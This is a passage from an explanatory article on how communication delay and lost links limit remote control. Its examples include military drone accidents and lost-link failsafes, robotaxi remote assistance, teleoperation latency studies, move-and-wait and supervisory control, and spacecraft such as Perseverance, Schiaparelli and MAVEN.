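Local crews avoided the satellite delay but still found landing difficult. The Predator's forward camera gave them only a 30-degree view. The commander at Kandahar said the aircraft was so light at the end of a mission that landing in a crosswind was like trying to fly a paper aeroplane.

Having two crews also meant handing over control in flight. During one Predator handover, the crew carried out the checklist in the wrong order and switched off the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable, and it dived and crashed.

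The Air Force has since equipped the Reaper to take off and land by autopilot while a distant crew supervises by satellite. This cut the team needed at the airfield from about 55 maintainers to 10, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. Some flights still used the older arrangement afterward. A Reaper that crashed in the Mediterranean in December 2024 had taken off under a local crew, who passed it to a crew in Missouri, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*.

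### Did automatic landing reduce accidents?

Williams's review allows a rough comparison of two Army drones. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter with a controller like those for model aircraft. When the Hunter flew towards the pilot, the left and right controls were reversed from the pilot's point of view. The Shadow took off from a launcher and normally landed itself.

| | Hunter | Shadow |
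|---|---|---|
| Accidents reviewed | 32 | 24 |
| Involving human factors | 15 (47%) | 5 (21%) |
| Pilot error in landing | 7 | 0 |
| Pilot error in take-off | 3 | 0 |
| Failure of the automatic landing system | does not apply | 6 (25%) |

The Shadow had no accidents from pilot error in take-off or landing, but failures of its landing system replaced most of them. The figures are shares of accidents, not accidents per flight hour, so they do not show which drone was safer.

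Accident rates for the Air Force's large drones fell, but mostly for reasons other than automatic landing. By the 2011 fiscal year they had 3.8 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, a lower rate than the F-16 fighter's, even though the Reaper did not yet land itself. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, an Air Force safety engineer attributes the improvement to redesigned aircraft and systems. The Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators by March 2009, and only 15% of the accidents happened during landing. On those figures, perfect automatic landings would have saved about ten aircraft.

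Automatic landing also does not remove human error from the rest of the flight. According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, human error accounted for 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17% in the previous three years. Flying hours were falling, so crews may have lacked practice.

Taking over from the automation can also be dangerous. In February 2024, a Reaper crashed just beyond the end of a runway in Africa. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the pilot started an automatic take-off but then missed the checklist step of moving the throttle to 100%. When the pilot switched to manual control, at a lower height than intended, the thrust dropped to match the throttle setting. The pilot realised what was happening too late to recover. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost a $25.8 million aircraft.

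A drone called the Altair had a similar problem during a Coast Guard test. A fuel switch was in the wrong position at the operator's station taking control, so the engine stopped at the handover. The drone was high enough for the engine to be restarted before the aircraft came down.

### What happens when the link drops

A drone in the lost-link state no longer receives its operator's commands. Designs vary, but a typical response has several steps.

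When the link drops, the drone first waits for a set time, because radio links often drop for a moment, for example when the aircraft banks and its body blocks the antenna. The wait might be under a second on a small drone flown by hand, and several seconds or more on a large one following a planned route. A longer wait means fewer needless diversions, but it leaves the drone flying unsupervised for longer. With a ten-second wait, an aircraft at 60 m/s travels 600 m before it responds.

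If the link stays down, the drone may hover or circle while it waits for the link to recover. It may then climb to clear obstacles and possibly restore the radio path. If that fails, it flies a stored route to its launch point or another safe place and lands. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009) reported that Army drones were already turning back and landing themselves. A drone that can't reach a landing place may have to end its flight deliberately, ideally over empty ground.

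The operator has to load these instructions while the link still works and update them as the drone moves. Air traffic controllers need to know them too. They cannot direct a drone that has lost its link, but they can move other aircraft out of its way if they know its route, height and timing. If the drone switched to a better route on its own, they would no longer know which airspace to clear. In the United States, the drone can set its transponder to code 7400, which identifies it on radar as having lost its link.

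A drone that loses its link may not follow its emergency plan. On 4 September 2017, a Predator was 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East region when a new crew took over. About a minute later, they lost all video and control. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*, the crew asked radar stations and a fighter aircraft to search around its last position and along its stored emergency route. Nobody found the aircraft or a crash site. Aviation Today (2019) reported that the official investigation concluded the crew had lost the link and could not restore it for "unknown reasons". It is therefore unclear whether the Predator began its emergency route.

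In September 2009, a Reaper over Afghanistan did not enter its failsafe mode after its crew lost control, and the Air Force shot it down.

A return-home rule can also cause an accident even when it works as designed. A drone inspecting the underside of a bridge might lose its signal and climb into the deck. Wind can also stop a drone from getting home. Suppose a small drone flies at 15 m/s through the air, with a 10 m/s wind behind it. It covers the first 2 km in 80 seconds, but flying home against the wind takes 400 seconds. If it has five minutes of battery left when the link drops, it will come down 500 m short, perhaps on a road. Landing straight away would have been safer, but a fixed return-home rule doesn't allow that.

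Plans made before take-off can contain errors that nobody notices until an emergency. An early Global Hawk, a large and highly automated Air Force drone, developed a temperature problem and landed safely at a preprogrammed alternate airport. A bug in the planning software had set the taxi speed at that point to 155 knots. When the crew told the drone to taxi, it accelerated and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

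While the link is working, a drone and its crew can share the work of handling an emergency. When a Reaper's engine failed in August 2025, the aircraft automatically tried to restart it five seconds later, and again soon after. Both attempts failed, as did two manual restarts by the crew. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, the crew then chose a relatively isolated patch of ground for a forced landing. It makes sense to automate engine restarts because they are urgent and need little judgement. The crew had a little longer to choose where to land, and that choice affected people on the ground.

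### Are robotaxi companies repeating the military's mistakes?

Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises a 2026 argument in IEEE Spectrum by Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot. She points to delayed communication, confusing controls, overloaded or bored operators, inadequate training, and poor planning for emergencies.

Most American robotaxi agents only advise the car. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares Waymo's agents to air traffic controllers because they do not steer, while Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that remote support staff are "drivers in a practical sense". Changing Lanes is right that the car controls its own motion, but the agent in Austin who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus still had a large influence on what the car did.

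Cummings's lesson about delay is the weakest part of the comparison. She cites a Waymo agent who told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on video, when it had already turned red. A remote pilot with delayed video might overcorrect and lose control of the aircraft. Waymo's agents don't steer, so they can't make that mistake, but their advice can still be out of date. Cummings would move Waymo's overseas agents closer, but this would save only a fraction of a second. It would help more if the car checked the light itself just before moving.

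Her point about controls is stronger. Williams found that many drone accidents involved confusion over what the operator had commanded. On the Predator, the key presses for the lights were almost the same as those for cutting the engine. The confusion also occurred with drones that people directed through menus instead of flying by hand, which is much like how robotaxi agents work. Cummings also says that some companies operate autonomous shuttle buses with video-game controllers, and that confusion over modes contributed to a recent crash in Orlando.

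Her point about training also holds, since the United States has no national qualification for remote agents.

The comparison between drones and robotaxis works best for emergencies. A drone's lost-link plan is designed for when nobody answers, and it gives the drone a specific place to go. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that the San Francisco power cut also took down mobile networks. The Waymos that stopped at junctions during the power cut needed a better place to wait.

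### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Under the current US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, the pilot or a network of observers must keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that this is a serious limitation after disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. Part 107 also prohibits one person from flying more than one drone at a time without a waiver.

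The FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, in August 2025 to make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. President Trump had ordered a final version by 1 February 2026, but the FAA missed that date (DroneXL, 2026). Congress had set a separate deadline of 7 December 2026. The rule was still under White House review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

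The most contested proposal would require some crewed aircraft to give way to drones if the crewed aircraft do not broadcast their position. It would not apply near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A drone's operator can't look out of a window to spot other aircraft. If a drone at 30 m/s and a light aircraft at 60 m/s are 1 km apart and flying straight at each other, they will meet in about 11 seconds. A command can reach the drone in that time, but somebody supervising 20 drones might not notice the danger soon enough to send one.

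Part 108 would rely on more automated aircraft and put more responsibility on the operating company, which should make it easier for one person to supervise several drones. Such supervision works well if problems arise one at a time. If a network failure affected all 20 drones at once and each needed 30 seconds of attention, the last would wait nine and a half minutes, so each drone would need a safe response of its own.

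### Jamming

In war, an enemy can break the link by jamming it, which means transmitting enough radio noise to drown out the operator's signal. Atherton, writing for the defence news site C4ISRNET in 2018, said that American drone missions had depended on radio frequencies free of interference. He described CODE, a Pentagon research programme whose developers were told to expect no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. The defence analyst Paul Scharre estimated that this might allow a snapshot every other second. Each picture could then be only about 12 kilobytes. A supervisor could use such pictures to follow what an aircraft was doing and send it a new goal, but not to fly it.

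Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that low-cost, semi-autonomous drones are changing combat in Ukraine and the Middle East. Operators control some drones in Ukraine through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot jam but which limits how far the drones can fly. Other drones navigate more of the route by themselves. Jamming can also block satellite navigation, so a drone programmed to return home may be unable to do so unless it can find its position another way, for example by comparing camera images with a stored map.

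Jamming also makes it harder to choose what a drone should do when it loses its signal. If it always turns back after ten seconds without one, an enemy can force it home by jamming the signal. If it carries on with its task, the operator can no longer stop it.

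## How much delay can a remote operator tolerate?

Even a link that never drops can be too slow for the job. Someone steering a car continuously begins to lose control when the delay reaches a few tenths of a second, but an operator moving a robot arm one step at a time can tolerate a delay of minutes, as long as nothing goes wrong during the wait.

### Why late corrections make things worse

Delay makes steering unstable because the operator corrects an error that has already changed. Suppose a remotely driven car drifts towards the left of its lane. The driver sees the drift late and steers right. The car comes back to the middle, but on the screen it is still too far left, so the driver keeps steering right. By the time the car reaches the middle on the screen, the real car is far to the right and needs a larger correction the other way. Each swing can be wider than the last, until the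 car leaves the road.

Control engineers measure lateness as a fraction of a full swing, from left to right and back again, which is 2π radians. If the car swings at ω radians per second, a delay of τ seconds makes every correction ωτ radians late, so a delay that hardly matters for a slow drift can be serious for a quick wobble. A correction that arrives half a full swing late (π radians) pushes the car the way it is already going.

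Late corrections build up only if they are strong enough. At the crossover frequency, the correction is exactly as large as the error that prompted it. Faster wobbles get weaker corrections and die away. The phase margin is the extra lateness that the loop can absorb at the crossover frequency before its corrections arrive half a swing late. The driver's reactions and the car's steering have already used up some of that half swing before the network adds any delay. The largest extra delay the loop can take is the phase margin φ divided by the crossover frequency ω:

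$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\varphi}{\omega}$$

A control loop with a phase margin of 0.7 radians at 3 radians per second becomes unstable at about 0.23 seconds of extra delay. Only the total delay matters, whether it affects the picture sent to the operator or the command sent back.

A driver who corrected more gently, with a crossover at 1 radian per second and the same margin, could tolerate 0.7 seconds of delay. But the car would take about three times as long to recover from a gust or settle into a bend, which is safe only at low speed.

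### Simulated drives with delay

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, tested the effect of delay in a driving simulator. They made 180 runs along winding routes at 30 km/h, with different delays added to the link. An algorithm steered instead of a person, finding the lane markings in the delayed video and aiming the car along the middle of the lane.

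The system itself added about 70 milliseconds of delay, nearly all of it in the video. The total in the table includes this delay and the typical delays that Khalil and Kwon measured in each direction.

| Added video delay | Added command delay | Total delay, roughly | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 70 ms | 30 of 30 |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 145 ms | 28 of 30 |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 220 ms | 15 of 30 |
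| 225 ms | 0 ms | 295 ms | 11 of 30 |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 295 ms | 9 of 30 |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 395 ms | 3 of 30 |

Khalil and Kwon describe this as a collapse from 100% to below 50% between 150 and 225 milliseconds of one-way video delay. Those figures are added delays, and half the runs had already failed at 150 milliseconds. The steepest fall came between 75 and 150 milliseconds of added delay (136 to 211 milliseconds of measured video delay). The two rows with a total delay of 295 milliseconds support the idea that only the total matters, since their 11 and 9 completed runs are too close to tell apart.

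The exact threshold is specific to this algorithm, which used the same steering settings regardless of the delay and could not predict where the car would be. There was also no traffic, and the delay stayed constant, whereas it would vary on a real mobile network.

Speed matters as much as delay. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Rules of Teleoperated Driving with Network Latency on Curvy Roads*, showed mathematically that the stability of a simple steering model depends on a single quantity that combines the two:

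$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\tau v}{l}$$

Here τ is the total delay, v the speed and l the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. The scaled delay is therefore the distance the car travels during the delay, measured in wheelbases. Doubling the speed has the same effect on stability as doubling the delay.

Bends reduce the tolerable delay further. In a simulation with a half-second delay, a car travelling at about 20 km/h, or one wheelbase per delay, wobbled on a straight path but stayed stable. With the same steering settings, it could not hold a circle of 5 m radius. At half the speed, it could follow both paths.

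Ji and colleagues also simulated a drive across a car park over a badly congested network, where the delay varied around an average of 0.46 seconds. Two patterns of delay with that same average produced nearly the same path when the top speed was 3 m/s, but the paths looked very different at 6 m/s. The researchers advise a remote operator to slow down when the delay is long. Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving helps because a car at 10 mph travels a third as far during the delay as it would at 30 mph.

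People slow down when the controls lag, without being told to. In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had 20 licensed drivers steer a simulated car through a double lane change between cones. Each person drove the course five times at each of seven delays, for a total of 700 runs.

| Delay | Average time on the course | Tracking error compared with no delay |
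|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 5.4 s | – |
| 100 ms | 6.2 s | 11% lower |
| 200 ms | 6.6 s | 4% lower |
| 300 ms | 6.6 s | 4% lower |
| 400 ms | 6.5 s | 19% higher |
| 500 ms | 5.7 s | 59% higher |
| 900 ms | 3.4 s | 3.7 times as high |

With delays of up to 300 milliseconds, the drivers followed the course as accurately as they had with no delay, but took about a fifth longer. They compensated for the delay by driving more slowly, much as the scaled-delay formula implies they should.

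At 900 milliseconds, however, the drivers went faster than they had with no delay. Lim and colleagues think the drivers had given up on controlling the car and just wanted to reach the end. Someone driving a real car near real pedestrians would presumably brake instead, so the simulator may exaggerate this effect. Experience helped only at short delays. With no delay, the four people who had driven for over ten years made about a third less error than the newest drivers, but at 900 milliseconds they were hardly any better.

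### Where the 300-millisecond threshold comes from

Researchers on remote driving often give 300 milliseconds as the longest delay a driver can manage. On one common scale, drivers barely notice a delay below about 170 milliseconds, adapt to delays of up to 300, struggle with longer ones and can hardly drive at all above 700. The numbers come from experiments like the one with the cones, in which people steer and brake continuously. Lim and colleagues cite a 1988 driving-simulator study for the 170-millisecond figure.

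The study's evidence for a 300-millisecond limit is suggestive but not precise. In the statistical comparison, tracking error was clearly worse than with no delay only at 500 milliseconds and above, and the rise at 400 could have been chance. In the sample runs shown, however, the car hit one cone at 300 milliseconds and eight at 400. The limit for this task is probably between 300 and 500 milliseconds, and it would be lower for a faster car or a tighter bend.

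Researchers also mean different things by "delay". Lim and colleagues delayed the driver's commands and counted the delay around the whole control loop, whereas others count only the time from the camera to the screen. A system could keep its video delay under a 300-millisecond limit and still take half a second to respond to the steering wheel.

None of this sets a limit for remote assistance, because the car's own software does the steering and the agent takes several seconds to answer anyway. Robotaxi companies reported one-way delays to Senator Markey that were mostly below 300 milliseconds, but an answer can still be out of date by the time it reaches the car, so these figures do not show that remote assistance is safe.

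### Is the network still the main problem?

Measurements on a real car suggest that the mobile network now causes only a small part of the delay. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) fitted out a Kia Soul for remote driving in Luxembourg. A small packet of data took 28 milliseconds to cross the commercial 5G network and return, and a driving command and its acknowledgement took 47 milliseconds. But the camera picture took an average of 202 milliseconds to reach the driver's screen, and sometimes over 300. Because of the steering system, the delay in carrying out a command could reach 750 milliseconds. The researchers judged the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h.

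Members of the same group later measured the whole loop more precisely, with motion sensors on both steering wheels and a light in front of the camera. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) reports a total delay of about 500 milliseconds, with up to 60% of it between the driver turning the wheel and the car's steering wheel moving. At 20 km/h, a car travels 2.8 m in 500 milliseconds, or about one wheelbase. This delay was enough to make the simulated car wobble on a straight path.

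Varga and Haidegger go further in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* and argue that people, not networks, now limit remote operation. In their view, 5G can already support most applications in good conditions. Operators still struggle to form an accurate picture of a distant place, cope with the workload and use awkward controls, and a faster network would not solve any of these problems.

Varga and Haidegger watched five people use a surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. The round-trip delay was below 20 milliseconds, but performance still varied a great deal with experience, and force feedback gave novices more to think about instead of helping them. Removing the delay therefore does not make up for inexperience. The test cannot show whether delay or experience matters more, because the delay was the same for everyone. Varga and Haidegger describe the study as preliminary.

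They are probably right about networks, at least where 5G coverage is good, but that doesn't mean delay has stopped mattering. They say remote driving requires a video delay of less than 100 milliseconds, and the Luxembourg car's delay was twice that, mostly because of its cameras, computers and screens. They also accept that occasional long delays remain a problem. A driver who has adapted to a delay of 200 milliseconds may be unprepared for a sudden one of 600.

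### Move and wait

At delays of a second or more, people working with robot arms stop trying to control them continuously. In 1963, Thomas Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell at MIT had people pick up a small block with a simple remote hand at delays of up to 3.2 seconds. People made a move, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. Many engineers had assumed that such delays would make remote handling impossible. Ferrell (1965) reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously.

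Moving and waiting avoids instability because the operator never corrects an error from an old picture. The cost is time, which is easy to predict:

$$T = T_0 + N(t_d + t_r)$$

T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, t_d is the round-trip delay, and t_r is the operator's reaction time after each wait, about 0.2 seconds. For a given delay, the total time increases linearly with the number of waits.

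Take a task that needs 20 seconds of movement and 8 waits, and ignore the reaction time, which adds less than 2 seconds:

| Round-trip delay | Time spent waiting | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, about the Moon's | 24 s | 44 s |
| 20 minutes, within the range for Mars | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min 20 s |
| 48 hours, for Voyager 1 | 16 days | 16 days and 20 s |

The last two rows extend the formula to delays far longer than the few seconds Ferrell tested. An operator who had to wait two days to see each result would plan each move much more carefully and try to combine several into one, but even a single combined move would take two days to check.

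Ferrell found that the number of waits rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the permitted final error. Halving the permitted error from 10 mm to 5 mm therefore adds as many waits as halving it again to 2.5 mm.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) confirmed the straight-line relationship with a more capable arm. Black used two video tape recorders to create a 3.5-second delay. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg. The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it. The formula predicts such a large increase for short, fiddly jobs, since a 5-second task with 12 waits would take about 49 seconds.

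Final positioning suffered most. Without delay, people had made up for the poor sense of depth on a television screen by jiggling the arm around the target until it looked right. They couldn't do that with a 3.5-second delay, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. Their own arms also drifted while they waited, and the robot's arm copied the drift. Black recommended a brake to hold the robot's arm still.

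A version of this strategy can also steady a moving car. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024), in *Act-and-Wait Strategy for Mitigating the Effect of Latency in Remote Driving*, simulated a car whose steering settings suited a half-second delay. When the delay rose to 1 second, the car swung out of control. Switching the steering corrections on and off in a regular cycle made it stable again without changing the settings. The car keeps moving during each pause, so this helps it follow a path but does not help it avoid a pedestrian who steps out. Moving and waiting is enough on its own only when the machine and everything around it can safely stand still.

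### Predictive displays

A predictive display is meant to let the operator steer without waiting for the delayed video. A computer uses the commands already sent and an approximate model of how the vehicle responds to estimate where the vehicle will be when the next command arrives. It draws the vehicle at that position over the delayed video, and the operator steers the drawn vehicle instead of the one in the video. If the prediction were perfect, the operator could steer as though there were no delay.

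NASA was interested in how delay would affect remote driving on the Moon. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966), 30 people followed a course at 2 to 5 mph with commands that took effect 2.6 seconds late. At 5 mph a vehicle covers 5.8 m in that time, so a driver without a predictor has to judge each turn nearly 6 m early.

A predictive display can only predict what its computer has a model of. It can work out where the vehicle will go on firm ground, but it will be wrong if the wheels slip, and it cannot show a child who ran into the road after the camera took the latest picture. It can therefore raise the delay at which steering becomes unstable, but it cannot warn the operator of a new hazard any sooner. Its errors also grow with the delay, because small mistakes in the model have more time to add up.

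### Force feedback

Many remote arms let the operator feel what the robot touches by pushing back on the control handle. Delay makes this dangerous. When the robot touches a wall, the push reaches the operator's hand late and shoves it backwards. The handle sends that movement to the robot as a new command, so the robot pulls away, the force vanishes, and the hand moves forward again. The handle and robot can start to shake back and forth before the operator has made any decision. Ferrell demonstrated this instability in the 1960s.

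Engineers can keep the loop stable by making the link passive, which means that it never puts out more energy than the operator and the robot have put in. This prevents the shaking from building up. But it also makes a hard wall feel soft and the handle feel heavy, and both effects grow with the delay.

Even when force feedback is stable, it still arrives late. With a 3-second delay, the operator feels a collision up to 3 seconds after it happens, by which time the robot may have crushed whatever it was holding. With delays that long, it is often better to show the force on a screen, which cannot push the operator's hand. Black suggested this after finding that people sometimes jammed the arm against an object by accident and wasted several moves working out why it was stuck.

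### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, the machine runs the fast control loops itself, so communication delay no longer makes them unstable. The operator also waits less often. For example, if the robot can pick up a block by itself, the operator waits once for the result instead of after every small movement.

McCandlish (1967) built an early simulation of supervisory control at MIT, described in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. The operator used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and put it in a hole. The operator could steer the fingers directly or start one of three automatic routines to grip and lift the block, search for the hole, or lower the block and release it. The routines relied on simulated touch sensors and ignored steering commands while they ran, but the operator could switch them off.

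The routines helped with difficult tasks, though they reduced the need for close watching more than they saved time. They took longer to learn than direct control. Operators still liked to watch a routine run to reassure themselves that it was working.

Routines should save far more time when delays are much longer. If three routines replaced all eight moves in the earlier example, the operator would wait 1 hour instead of 2 hours 40 minutes with a 20-minute round trip, and 6 days instead of 16 with a 48-hour round trip.

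McCandlish also found that people did not seem to perform worse when they saw occasional pictures instead of continuous video. He concluded that a low-bandwidth link might be enough for remote handling.

Supervisory control fails when the machine encounters something its routines do not cover. It then has to stop and wait for instructions from the operator, which brings back the full delay and works only if stopping is safe.

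### Moving the operator closer

The most direct remedy for delay is to shorten the distance between the operator and the vehicle. The US Air Force did this when it stationed crews at Kandahar to land its drones by direct radio. In space, it would mean sending astronauts to orbit a planet and drive robots on its surface.

Astronauts on the International Space Station have rehearsed controlling rovers from orbit. In November 2019, in a European Space Agency experiment called Analog-1, Luca Parmitano drove a rover in a hangar in the Netherlands and used its arm to pick up rocks, feeling them through a force-feedback control. The station is only about 400 km above the ground, but the signals went through relay satellites in a much higher orbit, so the round trip took about 0.8 seconds. A direct radio link would have been far quicker but would have lasted only the few minutes that the station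 was above the horizon.

An astronaut about 17,000 km above Mars, in an orbit that matched the planet's rotation, would have a constant view of the same robot. Signals would make the round trip in 0.11 seconds, compared with 6 to 44 minutes from Earth, so the astronaut could drive the robot directly at moderate speeds. But people would have to travel to Mars and survive there, which is much of what robots are meant to avoid. Nobody has yet travelled farther than the neighbourhood of the Moon.

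### Driving on the Moon from Earth

The Moon is about the farthest place where a person on Earth can drive a vehicle directly. Researchers were studying the effects of control delay before anything had driven there. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) had people follow a moving target using controls with a lag. The fastest part of the target's motion repeated every 3.75 seconds. A signal takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so a correction to that part would arrive more than half a cycle late and make the error worse.

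A slow enough vehicle avoids this. In the 1970s, Soviet crews in Crimea drove the rovers Lunokhod 1 and Lunokhod 2 about 10 km and 39 km across the Moon. The rovers' top speed was about 2 km/h, so they moved no more than about 1.4 m during the signal's round trip. The television pictures were a bigger handicap than the distance because a new one arrived only every several seconds. At top speed, a rover would travel another 5.6 m during a 10-second gap between pictures.

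The override time budget shrinks as a rover speeds up. Suppose a rock comes into view 10 m ahead of a lunar rover that can brake at 0.8 m/s², a plausible figure in the Moon's weak gravity. At 2 km/h, a stop command has to arrive within 17.6 seconds, which is ample time for the 2.6-second round trip of the signal between the Moon and Earth and one second for the driver to react. At 5 mph (8 km/h), the command has to arrive within 3.1 seconds, but the round trip and reaction still take 3.6. A driver on Earth would hit the rock, while an astronaut driving the same rover from a nearby base would have about 2 seconds to spare.

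## Why can controllers on Earth not rescue a distant spacecraft from a fast fault?

Controllers on Earth don't directly drive any vehicles beyond the Moon. They send a plan and find out later what happened. This is the move-and-wait strategy again, except that a single "move" may be a week of work and the vehicle can't always stand still while they wait. This works for a healthy spacecraft, and even for many broken ones, but not for one with a fast fault or a broken radio link.

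### How controllers command a spacecraft

Engineers and scientists agree on what the spacecraft should do, then turn it into a sequence, a list of commands with a time beside each one. They test the sequence on software that models the spacecraft, and sometimes on a copy of its computers, to check that it won't drain the battery, point a camera at the Sun or turn the antenna away from Earth at the wrong moment. They send the whole sequence during a session booked on a large antenna. The spacecraft stores the commands and carries them out by its own clock, often days later.

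Controllers must wait for a signal to travel to the spacecraft and back before they learn whether a command sequence arrived intact. They learn whether it worked only after the spacecraft has carried it out and reported back. A Mars rover typically gets a new plan every Martian day or so, while a plan for a spacecraft cruising between planets can cover weeks.

In an emergency, controllers can skip much of this and send one command for the spacecraft to carry out at once. The time from the fault to the arrival of that command is still

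$$t_{\text{rescue}} = 2L + W_{\text{down}} + H + W_{\text{up}}$$

Here L is the one-way delay, and W_down is the wait until the spacecraft can report the fault to an antenna on Earth. H is the time people need to understand the fault and prepare a command, and W_up is the wait until an antenna can send it.

Suppose an orbiter develops a fault just as it passes behind Mars, where it stays out of sight for 40 minutes. Its signal then takes 12 minutes to reach Earth. Engineers need three hours to prepare a response and wait another hour for an antenna, and their command takes 12 minutes to reach the orbiter. It arrives 5 hours and 4 minutes after the fault, and only 24 minutes of that delay is signal travel time.

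### What adds to the wait

NASA's Deep Space Network has antennas in California, Spain and Australia, spaced so that at least one site usually faces any spacecraft as the Earth turns. Dozens of missions share the antennas and book time well ahead. In an emergency, NASA can give one mission's time to another, but only after someone knows about the problem.

A fault can go unnoticed between tracking sessions. In 1989, the network tracked Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977 to visit Jupiter and Saturn, for about 12 hours a day. *Interruption of Voyager 2 Telemetry Signal*, a notice from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission, describes a Monday when the morning session went normally. When the afternoon session began, Voyager 1 was sending only a carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally has data encoded on it. Engineers sent commands to reset the electronics. Signals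 took 11 hours to make the round trip at the time, and the data returned about 31 hours after the engineers had noticed the problem.

Some spacecraft depend on a single antenna. In May 2025, NASA closed the Canberra dish that sends commands to Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 for upgrades scheduled to last until February 2026, with a few short breaks. Smithsonian magazine's *NASA Engineers Revive Long-Dormant Thrusters on Voyager 1* reports that before the closure, engineers revived a set of thrusters on Voyager 1 that had been unused for more than two decades. They wanted a spare set in case the thrusters in use clogged while nobody could send a command.

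Controllers may also be unable to reach a spacecraft because its antenna is pointing away from Earth. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a signal from Voyager 1 is now about 5,000 times fainter than the same signal would be from Mars when Mars is 20 light-minutes away. Distant spacecraft compensate with a dish that concentrates the signal into a narrow beam, and they have to keep that beam aimed at Earth. A spacecraft that turns to aim a camera or fire its engine may lose contact until it turns back.

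A planet can also block the signal. An orbiter close to Mars circles it in about two hours and can spend about 40 minutes of each orbit behind the planet, as seen from Earth.

The longest regular interruption is solar conjunction, when Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, about every 26 months. Hot, charged gas around the Sun can garble radio signals, so NASA stops sending commands for about two weeks in case a spacecraft receives a damaged one and does something unintended. Controllers send instructions in advance, but this works only if nothing unexpected happens.

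### A landing on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars on 18 February 2021. Mars was then 204 million km from Earth, so a radio signal took 11 minutes 22 seconds to arrive. The capsule carrying the rover entered the atmosphere at about 19,500 km/h, and the descent lasted about seven minutes.

| Time since entry | At Mars | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The capsule enters the atmosphere | The latest signals show it still in space |
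| about 4 min | The parachute opens | No news of entry yet |
| about 7 min | The rover touches down | No news of entry yet |
| 11 min 22 s | The rover has been down for over 4 min | News of entry arrives |
| about 18 min 20 s | The rover has been down for over 11 min | News of touchdown arrives |
| 22 min 44 s | The earliest possible reply to the news of entry arrives | |

The descent was therefore already over by the time controllers could watch it. If something had gone wrong at the top of the atmosphere, their fastest possible reply would have reached Mars almost 16 minutes after the rover landed or crashed.

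Controllers could do little more if a spacecraft landed when Mars was nearest to Earth. The one-way delay would still be three minutes, so even an instant reply would arrive six minutes after a fault. It would arrive before touchdown only if the fault occurred in the first minute of the descent. Landings seldom happen at such short range, because the journey takes about seven months and Earth has usually moved well ahead of Mars in its faster orbit by the time a spacecraft arrives. Perseverance, for example, landed four months after the planets' closest approach.

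Most landing faults leave far less time than seven minutes. In October 2016, a motion sensor on Schiaparelli, a European test lander, gave its maximum reading for about a second during the descent. The computer then calculated that the lander was below the ground, so it released the parachute and fired the braking engines for only about three seconds, while the lander was still about 3.7 km up. Signals were taking nearly ten minutes to reach Earth. Even a pilot orbiting Mars, with no signal delay, would have had well under a minute to recognise the error and restart the engines.

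People can still influence a landing, but only beforehand. They choose the site and write and test the software, and in the last hours before entry they can correct the spacecraft's course and update its estimate of its position.

### The loss of MAVEN

MAVEN was a NASA orbiter that had studied the atmosphere of Mars since 2014. It also relayed data from rovers on the surface, which made it an important part of NASA's communications network there (Bartels, 2026, *Mars orbiter MAVEN is lost, NASA confirms*). On 6 December 2025, it passed behind Mars, and the Deep Space Network did not pick up its signal when it should have reappeared. Its last health data had looked normal. Engineers later recovered a fragment of that day's tracking data, which suggested that MAVEN was rotating unexpectedly when it emerged from behind the planet and that its orbit might have changed.

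A spin is dangerous because it can turn the solar panels away from the Sun and the antenna away from Earth. The batteries drain while the antenna points at Earth too briefly for communication, or not at all. This is probably what happened to MAVEN, according to Free Press Journal's *NASA Ends MAVEN Mars Mission After Spacecraft Enters Unrecoverable Spin*.

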